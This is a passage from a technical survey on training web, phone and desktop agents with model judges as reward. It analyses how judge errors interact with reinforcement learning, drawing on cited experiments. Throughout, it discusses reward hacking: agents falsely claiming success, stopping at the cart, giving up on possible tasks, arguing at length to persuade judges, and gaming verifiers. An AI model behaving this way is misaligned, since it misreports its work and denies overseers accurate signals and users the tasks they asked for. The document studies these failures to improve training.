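Neither the outcome score nor the process score is always the right reward, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 for a task it considers completed, h for an honest report of a block, and 0 for anything else. On a blocked task, an agent that falsely claims success receives an average reward of f, where f is the chance that the judge accepts the claim. Reporting the block therefore gives the agent a higher average reward only if h is greater than f.

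On a possible task, the agent can falsely report a block. This earns g × h on average, where g is the chance that the judge believes the report. Trying the task earns p, the agent's chance of success, if the judge makes no errors on genuine attempts. Trying therefore pays better only if p is greater than g × h. Together, the two conditions are

f < h < p / g

If the judge accepts 10% of invented results and believes 40% of false reports that a task can't be done, and the agent succeeds on 30% of the possible tasks it tries, then h, the reward for a believed report that a task can't be done, has to be between 0.1 and 0.75 to discourage both inventing results and giving up on possible tasks. An outcome reward sets h at 0, which favours inventing results, and a full process reward sets it at 1, which favours giving up. On harder tasks, where the agent succeeds only 3% of the time, the upper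 limit falls to 0.075, which is below the lower limit, so no value of h discourages both.

Better checking of reported blocks lowers g and widens the range. Some blocks are easy to confirm because a screenshot shows a CAPTCHA or login page. A report that nothing matches the request is harder to confirm because the judge has to decide whether the agent searched thoroughly enough.

### Tasks designed to be impossible

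Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by writing tasks they know are impossible. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) treats an instruction as feasible only if it makes sense in itself and the current screen supports it. An instruction to click the delete button to save a file fails the first condition, and one to click the red button when every button is blue fails the second. In both cases, the correct action is to stop rather than click something else. This definition suits single steps better than whole tasks. An agent looking for a kettle may find it on the next page, so it would give up too early if it stopped whenever the current screen didn't support the request.

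The desktop benchmark OSWorld has 369 tasks, 30 of which are impossible. These test whether an agent can recognise requests for features that no longer exist or never did, and the agent passes them by declaring failure. An agent that declared failure on every task would score 8.1% overall, higher than the 5.0% that ZeroGUI lists for GPT-4o, an old model. Scores on impossible tasks therefore mean little without scores on possible ones.

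ZeroGUI also trains the agent on impossible tasks, which a model generates from screenshots and example tasks. The agent must answer "FAIL" to these. ZeroGUI's judge doesn't receive the agent's responses, so the reward for a correct "FAIL" has to come from another source, such as the label the task received when the model generated it. That label could be wrong if the model's information about the software is poor.

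ZeroGUI compares an agent trained with these tasks to one trained without them, on the same three applications it used to test the judge.

| Training tasks | Success on possible tasks | Success on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With impossible tasks | 25.4% | 41.3% |
| Without impossible tasks | 24.2% | 22.1% |

Training on the impossible tasks nearly doubled the agent's success at recognising such tasks and did not reduce its success on possible ones. The evidence is limited because these three applications contain only some of OSWorld's 30 impossible tasks.

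Even with these tasks, training as a whole made one agent, UI-TARS-7B, worse at recognising when a task was impossible. ZeroGUI raised its success rate from 11.3% to 15.8% on the benchmark's possible tasks, but only from 17.7% to 20.2% on the full benchmark. These figures imply that its success on the impossible tasks fell from about 90% to about 70%. The original 90% may partly reflect a tendency to give up, since it completed so few of the possible tasks. ZeroGUI suggests two explanations for the decline. The judge may lack the knowledge of the software needed to recognise an impossible request, and false successes may have made the agent overconfident.

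*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks from four datasets for tool-using agents impossible by removing a capability that each task required. The nine models it tested wrongly carried on with between 23.5% and 73.9% of the impossible tasks. Using several agents together reduced the average from 54.6% to 17.5%, and letting models reason before acting also helped. These rates don't measure how often agents wrongly abandon possible tasks, so an agent could achieve a low rate by giving up on those too.

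### How OpenWebRL handles blocks

When agents train on live sites, the impossible tasks usually haven't been identified in advance. In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues left out tasks on unstable or little-used websites before training began. During training, their software retries pages that fail to load and records why each run ended. The reasons include completion, the step limit, formatting errors, browser errors and failure to start. Repeated network errors can get a site blacklisted from future training.

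If the infrastructure fails or the judge takes too long to respond, the system can mask the run, which excludes it from the training update. Runs with other environment errors receive a reward of 0 without a verdict from the judge.

This record of causes does not cover every block. A page with a CAPTCHA or an out-of-stock notice can load normally, and the agent can then call "done" and explain the problem. The system records the run as complete and sends it to the judge. The judge's instructions cover only whether the agent completed the task and have no rule for honest reports of a block, so such a report should receive 0.

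Removing groups with identical rewards gives some protection. If the shop is out of stock in all five runs and the judge rejects every run, the agent learns nothing from the group. Yang and colleagues describe this filtering as a way to remove tasks that are too easy and groups dominated by environment failures.

The protection fails when a site blocks only some of the runs. Suppose the agent buys the kettle in two runs before it sells out, and honestly reports in three others that it is sold out. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each honest report has an advantage of about −0.8. Training then makes those reports less likely, although the agent had no better option in those runs.

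It also fails when the judge accepts a false claim of success. If all five runs are blocked and the judge believes one agent's claim to have made the purchase, that run gets an advantage of +2, and the four runs that honestly report the block get −0.5 each. This can happen often even if the judge is fairly strict. If each run on an impossible task has an independent 10% chance of ending in a false claim that the judge accepts, about 41% of groups of five will contain between one and four such runs. The system keeps those groups, and the only runs rewarded in them are false successes.

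Yang and colleagues also searched the agent's reasoning for phrases about CAPTCHAs, denied access and similar obstacles. The number of steps with such phrases stayed at about two per run during training. Their share of all steps rose from 14.2% to 23.7%, mainly because the average run shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. These figures do not show whether the agent became more likely to give up or to invent results.

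### Tasks that expire

Many tasks become impossible because the website changes after the task is written. Several projects have measured this while updating older benchmarks. *WebCanvas* (2024) and Xue and colleagues both rechecked samples from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks with recorded solutions. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports how many tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark were left out by the developers of Browser Use, a tool for web agents. Yang and colleagues used another version of WebVoyager, edited by the developers of Fara-7B.

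| Benchmark | Who checked it | Tasks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | *WebCanvas* | 780 | 96 (12%) had expired |
| Mind2Web | Xue and colleagues | 650 | 47% were invalid or had an outdated recorded solution |
| WebVoyager | Browser Use | 643 | 55 (9%) removed as "impossible" |
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B's developers | 643 | 48 (7%) removed as infeasible, others updated |

The two Mind2Web figures cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show that the share of expired tasks rose from 12% to 47% in a year. *WebCanvas* excluded tasks with specific dates or times before counting, so it left out many of the tasks most likely to expire. Xue and colleagues included tasks that were still possible but whose recorded solution no longer worked. If a shop moves its search box, for example, the recorded clicks fail, but a customer can still buy the same product. An outdated recording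 doesn't affect a judge that reads what the agent did.

The WebVoyager counts also depend on whether the developers updated or deleted old tasks. Updating the date in a hotel booking can make the task possible again, while deleting the task makes the benchmark smaller. This may partly explain why both counts are well below the 22% of WebVoyager tasks that the WebHarbor project found to be out of date.

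Like model judges, people can mistake a hard task for an impossible one. *Emergence WebVoyager* found that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use removed were merely difficult. Another developer, Skyvern, made some tasks easier, for example by changing a request for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, although an agent could find a five-star recipe by looking through more pages of results. Removing or easing such tasks raises an agent's score without improving the agent.

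Manual checks are more practical for benchmarks than for training systems. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) presents a benchmark whose developers promise to check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals, and to archive each earlier version so that old scores can still be interpreted. OpenWebRL trains on about 2,200 tasks, and other systems use many more. A training system could flag tasks that no run completes, but some of those will be possible and only too hard for the current agent. Frozen copies of websites avoid most of this problem, because they change only when the developers change them.

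### Outdated answers and outdated judges

Sometimes the task is still possible but the reference answer is wrong. *WebFovea* found that in 13 of its 100 tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the live site or used a different definition. For example, a figure for global warming potential depends on whether it covers 20 years or 100. A wrong reference answer causes a false rejection when the agent correctly reports the current figure.

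An outdated reference answer can also cause a false success. The model behind the agent may have learned the old figure before the site changed. An agent that answers from memory will then match the reference answer, while one that visits the site and reports the new figure will not. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, so that someone checking a mismatch can tell whether the site has changed since.

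*Mind2Web 2* (2025) reduces the problem by using judges that can assess answers even when they change over time. Its tasks require information but don't tie the agent to one site, so the agent can use another source if a page disappears.

A model judge's knowledge can be outdated. This matters most when the judge has to decide whether something missing from the screenshots is "commonly known to exist", as the Universal Verifier does. If a restaurant closed after the judge's training ended, the judge could treat an agent's honest report as a failure to search properly. A judge could also accept an old price that the agent gave from memory if the judge's own training data contained the same price.

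Relative dates cause a similar problem. Rosset and colleagues' examples include a concert "this upcoming Saturday" and jobs posted in the past week. A judge can't check these conditions without the date of the run, which may have taken place weeks before the judge evaluates it.

It is unclear how often outdated knowledge misleads judges. Lù and colleagues describe four kinds of judge error, and none involves outdated knowledge. Developers can reduce the risk by giving the judge the date and location of the run and telling it to trust the pages the agent visited over its own memory. This doesn't help if the agent never opened the relevant page, because the judge then has only its memory to check the agent's answer against.

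## How training amplifies some judge errors and averages out others

Random judge errors slow an agent's learning without changing its direction. But if the judge tends to count one kind of failure as a success, such as stopping at the cart without checking out, training can make that failure more common.

### Random errors slow learning down

Suppose a judge accepts any failed run with probability a and rejects any successful run with probability b, regardless of how the agent failed or succeeded. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is

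a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a judge passes a fraction a of failed runs and rejects a fraction b of successful ones, and each pass gives a reward of 1, an agent with success rate p receives an average reward of a + (1 − a − b)p. The constant a is the same however well the agent does. As long as a + b is less than 1, the average reward still increases with p, but more slowly than with a perfect judge. When the agent raises its success rate by 10 percentage points, its average reward rises by 0.10 with a perfect judge, but by only 0.06 if a is 0.3 and b is 0.1.

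Statisticians call the factor 1 − a − b Youden's index, or J. From the OSReward error rates given earlier, J is 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.66 for GPT-4o, 0.65 for GPT-5.2 and 0.46 for Qwen3-VL-30B. If their errors were random, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 would give an agent almost the same incentive to succeed, even though GPT-4o accepts many failures and GPT-5.2 rejects many successes. On the hard set, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.5% of failures, so its J there can't exceed 0.015, and its verdicts on such runs are nearly useless as rewards.

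*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how J affects training with GRPO, a method that compares runs on the same task. It models training as natural selection between correct and incorrect ways of answering. The average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Incorrect answers therefore gradually die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Random errors that leave J positive slow learning but don't change its outcome, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

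They tested this by training a small model to write Python programs and adding random errors to its rewards. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| J | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
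| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether the models trained on noisy rewards would have caught up.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show how errors cancel in a simple case. If an error reverses every verdict in a group with probability q, each advantage A becomes −A with that probability. Its average is then (1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A, which has the same sign as A whenever q is below one half. In their coding experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, reversing the verdicts in up to 20% of groups lowered the average test score by less than one percentage point, though the margins of error allow losses of up to 2.9 points with 20% of groups reversed and 4.3 points with 5%.

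Judges usually err on individual runs rather than whole groups, which can change how runs rank within a group. In the same experiments, errors on individual runs lowered the score somewhat more than errors on whole groups. The best score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with 10% of groups reversed and 0.864 with 10% of individual runs reversed, though the last figure comes from only two training runs. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the model attempted a task, so no particular wrong program was reliably rewarded.

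### Errors that favour particular failures

Suppose an agent attempts the kettle task eight times. It buys the kettle once, stops at the cart twice, and fails in other ways five times. The judge wrongly accepts both cart runs but scores the other six correctly. The rewards are therefore three ones and five zeros, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.48. Each accepted run has an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected run about −0.77, so two thirds of the positive advantage goes to the two false successes. With an accurate judge, the real purchase would have had an advantage of about +2.65 and each cart run about −0.38.

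If the judge regularly accepts cart runs, its error is systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for errors that depend on the task and on what the model produced. The model can learn to trigger or avoid such an error, so the judge's error rates can change during training even if the judge does not.

Filtered imitation, in which the agent copies only accepted runs, gives the simplest illustration. Suppose behaviour i makes up a share xᵢ of the agent's runs, and the judge accepts a fraction fᵢ of them. If the agent learns to reproduce the accepted runs exactly, the behaviour's new share is

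xᵢ′ = xᵢfᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼfⱼ

The denominator is the judge's average acceptance rate over all the agent's runs, so a behaviour becomes more common if the judge accepts it more often than average, and less common if the judge accepts it less often.

The table shows two agents over two rounds of imitation with a hypothetical judge that accepts 90% of real successes, 50% of convincing failures such as cart runs, and 5% of obvious failures.

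| | Real successes | Convincing failures | Obvious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent at the start | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| After one round | 58% | 32% | 10% |
| After two rounds | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Weaker agent at the start | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| After one round | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| After two rounds | 24% | 73% | 3% |

The stronger agent's convincing failures become more common in the first round, when the average acceptance rate is 31%, and less common in the second, when it is 69%. The weaker agent has so few real successes that its average acceptance rate stays below 50% in both rounds. Its real successes don't outnumber its convincing failures until the fourth round. If the judge accepted real successes and convincing failures equally often, that would never happen, and the agent would end up with ten convincing failures for every real success.

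Another problem is that small groups often contain no real success. When an agent succeeds in 2% of its runs, about 85% of groups of eight contain only failures (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). At the acceptance rates above, the judge would accept at least one failure in about seven in ten of those groups. GRPO would therefore reward only failures in roughly 60% of all groups.

A judge can have a good overall J and still accept one kind of failure so often that training makes it more common. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, so J is 0.7. One kind of failure makes up 7% of runs, and the judge accepts it 95% of the time. After one round of imitation, that failure makes up 16% of runs, and the judge's false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 51%. The agent's success rate has also risen, to 66%, so training appears to be going well. But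 because the judge accepts this failure slightly more often than it accepts a success, the failure would become more common than success after about 27 rounds.

### When a failure becomes a habit

When a judge systematically accepts a mistake as success, training is most likely to make that mistake a habit if the agent already makes it sometimes, if it is an easier way to earn reward than doing the task, and if it earns reward on many different tasks.

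Training can reinforce a mistake only if the agent makes it. In the model by Rad and colleagues, a behaviour with zero probability at the start stays at zero. An early stop that an agent makes once in 100,000 runs would probably never occur during OpenWebRL's 43,200 judged runs. Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of starting frequency by rewarding every answer that contained a chosen three-token phrase, whether or not the answer was right. Among phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers, those that were rare at the start became rarer still and did no harm, while common ones made performance collapse. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" in its study of how a model's starting behaviour shapes later training.

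This makes it important which runs the agent imitates before reinforcement learning. For OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues had a larger model attempt each task four times, kept the runs that GPT-4.1 accepted, and chose the shortest accepted run for each task. The rule favours efficient runs, but a run that stops at the cart is usually shorter than one that goes through checkout, so if the judge accepts both, the rule would usually select the false success.

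Ease matters because an agent can't simply choose to succeed, and its attempts may fail. Suppose an agent that tries to buy the kettle succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise fails obviously, while an agent that aims only to fill the cart gets the right kettle into it 70% of the time. With the acceptance rates from the table, trying to buy earns an average reward of 0.305 and stopping at the cart earns 0.365, even though the judge accepts a real purchase nearly twice as often as a cart run. Trying to buy earns more once the agent can complete more than about 37% of purchases, but an agent that has learned to stop at the cart gets no practice at checkout.

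*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the general hypothesis that training moves a model towards an evaluator's blind spots because getting high rewards takes less computation there.

Some training formulas also favour short runs. Yang and colleagues describe a multi-turn form of GRPO that averages over the steps of each run, so each step of a 10-step run has 1.5 times the weight of a step in a 15-step run with the same advantage. If the judge accepts a run that stops early, training therefore reinforces each of its actions more strongly than the actions of an accepted run that completes the purchase. In ZeroGUI, the desktop and phone training system described earlier, Yang and colleagues average over all the steps in a group, so a step has the same weight however long its run is.

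*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that a flawed check can create an easy shortcut. Models received descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and had to write a general rule to explain the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual check tests only whether the rule gives every listed train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter check renames the trains first, so such a list fails.

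They trained two copies of the same model, one with each check. For the copy trained with the usual check, a gap between its scores on the two checks opened partway through training and kept growing. For the copy trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero. In a separate test of finished models, they counted 40 shortcuts on the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones, which is consistent with the argument about ease. But GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest. A shortcut that requires more thought can therefore still be attractive if it is more likely than an honest attempt to earn the reward.

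The last condition is that agents can exploit the same mistake on many tasks. If a judge misreads the price on one shop's pages, an agent can benefit from that error only at that shop. Announcing success without checking can work anywhere, so any task can reinforce it. Developers train on varied tasks to encourage general skills, but that variety can also favour general ways of satisfying the judge without completing the task.

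Recent theory supports this argument. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when training favours "reward-seeking" reasoning, in which a model thinks about how to earn the reward instead of only about the task. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring why a trait becomes more or less common in training, so that researchers can compare and test arguments like this one, which have so far been mostly qualitative. Both papers concern model behaviour in general, and neither measures how web agents respond to lenient judges.

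### Why false successes usually do more harm

In ZeroGUI's experiments, false successes affected training more than false rejections. Yang and colleagues suggest that a positive reward is more informative because it shows the agent what to do, while a zero reward only rules out one attempt among many.

In the clearest test, Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models got about 20% of answers right at the start and about 90% after training with an accurate checker. The researchers then introduced known kinds of errors into the checker.

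| The checker's error | Effect on the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Makes a moderate number of random mistakes | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in one common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Rises after a longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops rising too early |
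| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to near zero |

A model can escape a systematic false rejection by finding another correct way to answer. When the checker rejected answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. The other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector, so false rejections can also teach odd habits. If a judge rejected every run on one website, the agent would learn nothing from tasks there.

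When a judge consistently accepts the same kind of failure, the reward doesn't push the model toward a different approach. The checker that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every run then received the same reward, so learning stalled.

Whether performance plateaus or collapses depends partly on what else the model does when it triggers the error. In the "Certainly" case, the model added the word to a mostly sound calculation. In the "python" case, it wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage that an accurate checker would give to answers containing the trigger. A common trigger tends to cause a plateau if this number is positive and a collapse if it is negative.

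The kettle group of eight shows how the measure could apply to web agents. Suppose only the three accepted runs end with a confident message of completion. Their true advantages are +2.65, −0.38 and −0.38, which average +0.63. A judge that rewards confident messages would therefore probably cause a plateau, since they often accompany real purchases. The two runs that stopped at the cart average −0.38, so a judge that reliably rewards stopping there could cause a collapse. Real judges are less predictable than the checkers in this experiment, which accepted every answer containing the trigger.

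The overall false acceptance rate doesn't show which of these cases applies. In one variation, the checker accepted approximate answers only if they erred in one chosen direction, either too high or too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a checker that allowed errors in both directions, but the models trained with it did worse. A one-sided error probably pushes a model steadily towards overestimating or underestimating.

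Using an accurate checker for rewards at one step in ten largely prevented a plateau, though improvement still came late. To prevent a collapse, the researchers had to use the checker at every second step.

With random errors, it is less clear that false successes are worse than false rejections. Rad and colleagues call false successes "especially dangerous", but their evidence is the difference between 14.6% and 16.0% in the table above. Their formula suggests that which error is worse depends on how often the model succeeds. At the starting success rate of 12.8%, the advantage gap J/σ is 1.56 when all errors are false rejections and 0.68 when all are false successes. The formula assumes very large groups. In groups of eight, as in the experiment, the gaps come to about 0.75 and 0.60. The first gap shrinks more because so many false rejections leave most groups with no accepted run.

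When the model succeeds at 87.2% of tasks, random false rejections do more harm than random false successes. The reverse is true when the model fails at most tasks, so random false successes should slow a web agent more while it mostly fails, but this may not hold as it improves.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, but they caution that their test can't show which error is worse. Each error applied to a whole group, so a false acceptance turned every reward in the group into 1 and a false rejection turned every reward into 0. Either way, the model learned nothing from that group.

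In another experiment, they replaced the unit tests with a model judge that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.871 on the real tests, compared with 0.900 when the real tests supplied the rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct work, but the smaller one had lower precision. This fits the view that false successes do more damage than rejections of correct work, though each judge was used in only one training run, and a judge's precision also depended on how good the model's programs were.

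### Persistent errors that did not spread

Some systematic errors reward failures throughout training without making those failures more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 programming tasks. Zhang rewarded one version using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs pass every time, and the other using a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The training was otherwise identical, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

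The original tests inflated rewards by 8.4 percentage points. After 400 steps, however, the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, and based on the analysis, a gap larger than about 0.75 points is unlikely. The share of wrong programs that earned rewards was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow, even when training continued for twice as long. In repetitions with two other model families, this share stayed flat in one and declined in the other.

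These wrong programs met two of the conditions for amplification, because the tests accepted them consistently and the untrained models already wrote them. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach the models to exploit the tests. The other two conditions were probably missing. The programs looked like honest attempts, so they were probably no easier to write than correct ones. They also seem to have shared no trick that would work on other tasks, since all 55 wrong programs in the largest category of errors were different.

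Some of the inflated reward may have been harmless. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed only about 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of problems in the larger set.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which tasks would reward such programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Developers of web agents could similarly have people label a sample of the untrained agent's runs and look for kinds of failure that the judge often accepts. But Zhang's results come from short programming tasks and small models. Stopping early is easier for a web agent than finishing the task and can pass the judge on many websites, so it could spread in training even though these wrong programs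 did not.

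## What agents have learned from lenient judges

When a judge accepts too many failed runs, an agent's rewards can rise while its real success rate stalls or falls. This has happened in several training experiments. There is much less evidence about what the agents did to earn the extra reward, and some of the habits that lenient judging could teach are still predictions.

### One web agent, three judges

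The most direct comparison of judges comes from OpenWebRL, the system for training agents on live websites. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with GPT-4.1 as the judge, then repeated the training with two smaller judges. One was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model not specifically trained to judge. The other was an 8-billion-parameter "distilled" judge, which they had trained on 12,500 runs to reproduce GPT-4.1's explanations and verdicts.

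With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, the agent earned higher training rewards, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web was substantially lower. Yang and colleagues plot the curves but don't state their values. They call the result clear reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how developers assign reward instead of doing the task. The distilled judge worked about as well as GPT-4.1, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure.

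| Training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Distilled judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

A lenient judge gives more reward than a strict one for the same runs, so high reward doesn't prove that the agent learned to exploit Qwen3-VL-8B. In OSReward, the larger Qwen3-VL-30B accepted more than half of the failed runs. If Qwen3-VL-8B was similarly lenient, the agent's rewards would have been high from the first batch.

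The low success rate has two possible explanations. The agent may have learned to fail in ways that the judge accepts, or it may have learned very little, because a judge that accepts nearly everything leaves few groups of runs with mixed rewards to learn from. The judge's false acceptance rate would climb during training in the first case and stay roughly level in the second. Yang and colleagues don't describe what the agent did to earn its rewards, so the experiment shows that a poor judge can ruin training but not which explanation is correct.

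Training reward can also diverge from test success for reasons unrelated to the judge. When Yang and colleagues updated the agent three times on each batch of runs instead of twice, training reward stayed high, but test success peaked early and then declined. GPT-4.1 supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so a difference between two judges can't explain the decline. Yang and colleagues attribute it to reusing old runs too much.

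### Phone and desktop agents

A similar failure occurred on phones. *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging whether an agent had completed a task in an Android app. An earlier design, StepCritic, reads the agent's action history. The paper's design, GSAR, also gives the judge a screenshot of the completed task with the important parts marked.

On more than 300 labelled runs, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the underlying model, StepCritic was 76.8% accurate and GSAR 92.1%. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that StepCritic rejected few successful runs but accepted a little over 40% of failed ones, compared with 5–10% for GSAR. During training, StepCritic's rewards were "overly optimistic", and the resulting agents were less reliable. Both people and the GSAR judge assessed the agents' final performance, which makes this better evidence than a comparison scored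 only by models.

Zhang and colleagues also compared GSAR with programmatic rewards on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks that code can check. They trained the same agent on 42 tasks with each kind of reward. Its success rate on the full benchmark was 26.7% before training, 30.2% after training with GSAR and 32.8% after training with programmatic rewards. The GSAR judge, though over 90% accurate, therefore produced a little more than half the improvement that programmatic rewards did. But the benchmark has 116 tasks, so the gap between the two trained agents is only three tasks and could be due to chance.

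The earlier ZeroGUI comparison of desktop agents points the same way, though only weakly.

Model judges have supplied rewards for many other agents. According to Yang and colleagues, PAE and WebGym prompt a general model to judge, WebRL uses a judge trained for the purpose, and UI-TARS-2, a computer-use agent, uses a mixture. These judges aren't necessarily lenient. When Zhang and colleagues tested the judge design from DigiRL, an earlier phone-agent system, with Qwen3-VL-32B, its scores implied that it rejected nearly half of the successful runs and accepted only about 5–11% of the failures.

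WebRL trains its judge on runs by the current agent, so that the judge learns about new behaviour as it appears. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce reward hacking but treats keeping judges reliable through long training as an open problem.

### Shorter runs and longer reasoning

OpenWebRL's agent also changed its behaviour when GPT-4.1 was the judge. Yang and colleagues compared its runs on Online-Mind2Web at the start of reinforcement learning with those after 80 rounds. They searched its reasoning for phrases that mention blockers such as CAPTCHAs, summarise earlier attempts, plan another attempt, or argue that the task's conditions are met. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

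| | At the start | After 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Tokens per run | 10,900 | 7,900 |
| Steps that mention a blocker | 14.2% | 23.7% |
| Steps that summarise earlier attempts | 14.5% | 21.4% |
| Length of a step that mentions a blocker | 273 tokens | 440 tokens |
| Length of a step that summarises attempts | 332 tokens | 542 tokens |
| Length of a step with none of the four patterns | 282 tokens | 325 tokens |

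Agents also argued more often and at greater length that conditions were met, for instance by writing that a product "meets the requirements" or matches a price limit. Yang and colleagues give no figures for these arguments.

The agent still mentioned a blocker in about two steps per run, but it wrote more in each one. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 540 tokens about blockers per run at the start and 930 later.

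An agent could produce all of these changes by getting better at shopping or by getting better at persuading the judge. In the first case, it would reach the right kettle in fewer steps, recognise a blocked page sooner, and check the colour, capacity and price before finishing. In the second, it would settle for the first kettle that looked right, stop before checkout, and explain at length why the result met the request.

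The reward rules are a third possible explanation for the shorter runs. For the first 90 rounds, a training run that reached 15 steps without finishing received no reward. An agent that needed 14 steps on average would often have hit that limit, so it had a strong reason to finish sooner, whatever the judge accepted. The agent can also put several actions into one step, so it might have used fewer steps without taking fewer actions. Yang and colleagues did remove one possible cause by using a training formula that doesn't average over each run's steps in the way that favours short runs.

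The longer arguments are also weaker evidence of persuasion than they seem. Yang and colleagues counted phrases in the agent's private reasoning, which the judge never received. Those arguments could influence the judge only if they carried over into the final answer, and the counts don't cover final answers.

Two tests could help show whether an agent has become better at its tasks or better at persuading the judge. People could label a sample of accepted runs from early and late in training to see whether the judge's false acceptance rate had risen. Researchers could also remove the justifications from the final answers and judge the same runs again. If the agent had learned to persuade, the later runs should lose more acceptances than the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues read 100 runs that had been judged failures. That sample can reveal successful runs that the judge rejected, but it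 includes none of the failed runs that the judge accepted, so it can't show whether the agent learned to persuade.

### Controlled experiments with image questions

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task, in which a model receives an image and a question and should answer if the question is harmless and refuse if it is risky. They trained Qwen3-VL models of different sizes with flawed rewards, then used the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B to identify reward hacking in the results.

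The weakest reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. A better reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The table shows the share of responses that the larger model classified as reward hacking on clear-cut questions.

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the response only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 18.3% |
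| Form and keywords from the answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 11.9% |

Under the weakest reward, the smallest model's rewards rose while its responses got worse, and its hacking rate reached 48.1% on ambiguous questions. Larger models hacked less, but in 54.9% of comparisons the largest model's response was still worse than the one it gave before reinforcement learning.

A third reward added points for visual evidence, which it detected by keyword. This raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 25.5% to 27.7% on clear questions and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. The model could earn the points by naming objects without looking for them in the image. A web judge that gives credit for statements such as "all conditions are met" would let an agent do something similar. In a separate test with charts, using a model to check the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking, but the task was different,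 so the result doesn't cleanly show how much better a model is than a keyword search.

Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures and did not merely preserve old ones. They base this partly on a higher rate of hacking among responses that earned more reward than the model's response to the same question before reinforcement learning. That rate doesn't show whether the earlier response was also a hack. The drop in quality from the earlier model is stronger evidence.

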